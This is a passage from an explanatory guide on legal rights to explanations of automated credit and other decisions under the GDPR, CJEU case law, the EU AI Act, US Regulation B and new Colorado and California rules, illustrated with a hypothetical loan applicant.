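### When another company calculates the score

Article 22 is harder to apply when one company calculates a score and another refuses the loan. A German woman who could not get credit asked the credit agency SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

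The EU's Court of Justice, the CJEU (2023), held that a credit agency's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges were concerned that there would be a gap in protection if calculating the score did not count as a decision, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the lender could not, since lenders generally don't know how an agency arrives at its scores.

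Whether the ruling covers a particular score therefore depends on how lenders use it, which past outcomes can help establish. Suppose Ms A's lender had bought its scores from an agency. If the lender refused 196 of the 200 applicants with low scores, the agency would very probably have to explain the scores. If the lender approved 80 of the 200 after looking at other evidence, the agency could argue that its score was only one consideration.

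### What counts as an adequate explanation

A dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract led the court to consider how much a company must explain. An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, known in the case as CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand the score, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had met its obligations.

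CK went to a second court, which asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's answer included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account.

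In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the system works and of the result it produced. The owner must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, even if the system is complicated. The person must be able to understand which of their data the owner used.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation meets this standard. The judges reasoned from the purpose of the right, which is to let people understand the reasons for a decision so that they can contest it. Few people could work out those reasons from a complex formula. Ms A's lender might meet the standard with its formula, which has only three numbers and a threshold, if it explained them in plain words. A lender that used a neural network could not satisfy the judgment by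 sending applicants the network's weights.

Unlike the decision subject, an auditor can do much more with the formula than with a short summary. An explanation that lawfully informs the decision subject may therefore give an auditor almost nothing she can use, so she should ask the owner for the technical material separately.

The judges also suggested that, for a credit profile, a court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and Ms A's lender could give a true one in a single sentence about her postcode.

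But the judgment does not specify which counterfactual owners must choose, so they can cherry-pick. A lender could give an explanation that is short, clear and true, and still conceal the most important point.

### False explanations and trade secrets

The explanation that CK received appears to have been false. The information she was given suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the mobile operator used an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. The second Austrian court warned that the right of access would be useless if companies could give incorrect information.

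The CJEU's answer is only partly reassuring. An owner that describes an invented procedure breaks the law, because it has not described the one it "actually applied". CK could demand the profile that the agency had produced for the operator, and if the two results differed, the agency also had to explain why. However, the judges did not adopt the expert's list or require every explanation to contain enough information for the recipient to test it. They did confirm that people may check whether the data about them are correct. Ms A could therefore discover that the lender had recorded the wrong postcode, but not that it had misdescribed the effect of her postcode.

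The judgment is firmer on trade secrets. An owner who believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see. That person may get full or partial disclosure, but the owner cannot use secrecy to justify telling them nothing. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret was incompatible with this approach, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

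This procedure gives the formula to an authority or court that could check the explanation against it. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, and their staff have a duty of secrecy. But the judgment requires the authority or court to decide what the person may see, which is a different task from re-running her application. Anyone who brings such a complaint should ask the authority or court to do both.

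### The AI Act's two duties

The EU's AI Act adds two duties for high-risk systems. Under one, set out in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the supplier must provide instructions that enable the organisation using the system to interpret its output. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well it performs for particular groups. This should help the many banks that rely on their suppliers' assurances, but the article does not entitle Ms A to see the instructions.

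The other duty is to the person affected. The European Commission's *Article 86* covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those for credit scoring. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

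Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR comes first. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, this may limit the new right's practical effect. The right could still matter when an employee makes the final decision with the help of a score, because such a decision may not be "solely" automated but can still be based on the system's output. Article 86 does not require anyone to check the explanation.

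### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The European Union's postponement of high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Article 13 and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not mention. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, so Article 86 has formally applied since then.

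Article 86 of the AI Act probably doesn't give anyone a usable right yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule for classifying them is not yet in force. A claimant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that Article 86 needs nothing more. Article 111 is a more serious obstacle. It applies the Act to a high-risk system put into service before the new start date, December 2027, only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Any system that refuses someone before then is already in service, so on this reading Article 86 can't help that person. A court might read the provisions more generously, but anyone who asks for an explanation now would be wise to rely mainly on the GDPR.

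The exemption could also last well beyond 2027. If a developer has lawfully sold one copy of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling that system as long as the design doesn't change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private lenders and employers have no such final date. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole" in an interview for Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*.

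Owners will have a reason to describe their updates as minor. An auditor who has archived versions of the model can compare them and report what changed, but regulators and courts will decide which changes are significant.

### Reasons for a credit refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before lenders used neural networks. A lender generally must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered.

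In one respect this requires less than the European standard. According to the regulation's official commentary, the lender must name the factor but does not have to say how or why it counted against the applicant. The lender may write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the applicant had moved too recently.

The commentary is more specific about reference data than European law is. A lender that uses a scoring system can name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. It can also compare her with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

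Ms A received 30 points for income and 0 for postcode. If half of all applicants have each advantage, the averages are 15 and 10, so she is below average only on postcode. The invented lender has no applicants just above its threshold of 75, since every successful applicant scores 90. She matches their 30 points for income but has 20 fewer for postcode. Both methods therefore produce the same reason. A comparison with her neighbours would produce no reason, so the lender could not reasonably call that result substantially similar.

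Real lenders have more room to choose. Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation showed that even two groups of applicants who had only just passed can produce different leading reasons, so an auditor should ask about the reference data here too.

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars, issued in 2022 and 2023. It said a lender cannot excuse vague reasons by pointing to the complexity of its model, and cannot simply pick the nearest item from the regulation's sample form. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of what they bought, "purchasing history" is too general a reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone citing the circulars should first confirm their status. Even if they were withdrawn, lenders must still give reasons, because the circulars only interpret the statute and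 the regulation.

Lenders must still give reasons after the bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B in July 2026, but applicants can do less with those reasons. If Ms A learns that she was refused a credit card because of her postcode, she can no longer use the federal rule to challenge the lender's use of postcodes solely because of its effect on her ethnic group. She could still claim that the lender chose postcodes in order to exclude that group, but she would need evidence of intent, and a one-word reason does not provide it.

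No agency approves the reasons before a lender sends them. Bank examiners may review a sample later, and an applicant can sue if she believes the reasons she received are false. But she will seldom have grounds to suspect this unless the notice contradicts something she already knows.

### Colorado and California from January 2027

Two states will add broader rules on 1 January 2027. Colorado's law, SB 26-189, replaces an AI act from 2024 that the state never put into effect. California's rules are regulations under its consumer privacy law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares them:

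| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | Any size, including non-profits | Businesses that exceed a threshold for revenue (about $28 million a year) or for the personal data they handle or sell |
| Systems | Those whose output materially influences a decision | Those that decide without real human involvement |
| Fields | Lending, housing, education, employment, healthcare, insurance, essential government services and public benefits | The first five only |
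| Notice before use | A prominent notice that the organisation uses such a system | A detailed notice that includes the kinds of data used, the role of any human and the right to opt out |
| After a refusal | A plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it | On request, how the system processed the person's data, its output and how the business used it |

The two states differ most importantly in how they treat human reviewers. In Colorado, a tool that only guides or assists an employee can be covered if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. In California, the rules don't apply if the business's reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employer could easily write all this into a job description, so an auditor would have to look at how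 reviewers spend their time, what they can see and how often they depart from the recommendation.

California offers more to people covered by its rules. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a business must either let people opt out of the automated decision or let them appeal to a person who can overturn it. Exceptions include hiring and admissions systems that only assess a candidate's ability, provided they work for that purpose and do not discriminate unlawfully. An employer that relies on this exception is claiming that its system meets these conditions, and an outside audit could test that claim.

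Colorado lets people request instructions for correcting inaccurate data that contributed to a refusal, but they cannot correct opinions, predictions or scores. This would help an applicant whose income the lender had recorded wrongly, but not Ms A, because the lender has her correct postcode.

California's rules might not help her either, even though lending is on the list. The state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes much of what lenders collect from people who apply for personal loans. In California, she would probably still get most of her information from the federal notice.

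### What Ms A would be told

Suppose the invented lender obeys the law wherever it operates. Ms A would learn different things in different places:

| Law | What the lender would tell her | What an auditor would still have to find out about the statement |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | On request, that it used her income and postcode, and that a favoured postcode would have led to approval | Whether this is true of the model that refused her |
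| AI Act, Article 86 | On request, once the article applies to the system, what part the score played and what the main elements of the decision were | How much each element counted, and whether any reviewer had a real say |
| Regulation B | That the main reason was her postcode | Which comparison produced that reason, and whether a different postcode would have been enough |
| Colorado | That an automated system scored her application, and what part the score played in the refusal | Which input decided the result, if the description leaves it out |

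Only the GDPR explanation is likely to tell her directly what would have changed the decision. Under Regulation B, she might reasonably guess from the word "postcode" that living elsewhere would have changed it. But an applicant who also lacked steady income could be given "postcode" as one of two reasons and still be refused after moving.

She would not learn from any of these statements that her ethnic group is less likely to live in the favoured area, how many other people the rule excludes, or whether postcode predicts repayment once income and savings are known. The lender may never have investigated these questions, so it could respond honestly to every request without answering them. The auditor would need past decisions, information about group membership and evidence on repayment. An individual right to an explanation provides none of these.

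### Is a right to explanation worth having?

Some critics think such rights can replace accountability with the appearance of it. The technology law scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in 2017 of a "transparency fallacy". Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation, so a law that depends on their complaints may achieve little while seeming to protect them. The owner also writes the explanation and can often choose among several defensible versions. A regulator with limited staff may find it easier to check that a lender sends its letters than that its lending is fair.

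Individual explanations are also a poor way to find discrimination that shows only in aggregate figures. The owner may be accurate in every letter that gives a person's postcode as the reason for a decision, but none of the letters will show that one group receives more of them.

People cannot contest a decision if they don't know the reasons for it. The CJEU treats this as the main purpose of the right to an explanation, because without an explanation the right to object would not fully protect the people it was meant for. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), similarly describes an explanation as often the prerequisite for claiming compensation or taking legal action. A refused loan applicant who learns that the lender relied on their postcode can give a court or regulator something to investigate, where otherwise they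 would have little more than a suspicion.

An explanation also commits the owner to an account that an auditor can disprove if it is false. If the lender blamed Ms A's income, for example, the auditor could show that this was wrong. If the lender had been allowed to stay silent, the auditor could still have discovered the effect of the postcode, but she would have had no false statement to hold against the lender. A consumer group that collected several hundred explanation letters could look for patterns and choose which inputs to test first.

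The critics are right that the explanation itself is weak evidence, and more detailed letters would do little to fix that. Authorities would help more by regularly re-running the decisions behind a random sample of explanations and penalising owners whose accounts did not match the results. Owners would then have to consider the chance of being caught each time they wrote an explanation, even if the applicant never complained.

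CK's case supports both sides to some extent. More than five years after an Austrian court ruled in her favour, she was still trying to find out why she could not have a €10 phone contract, and few people would have persisted for so long. But the agency's reply, which she got only because she was entitled to ask, described her as a good credit risk and so exposed the contradiction with the operator's refusal.
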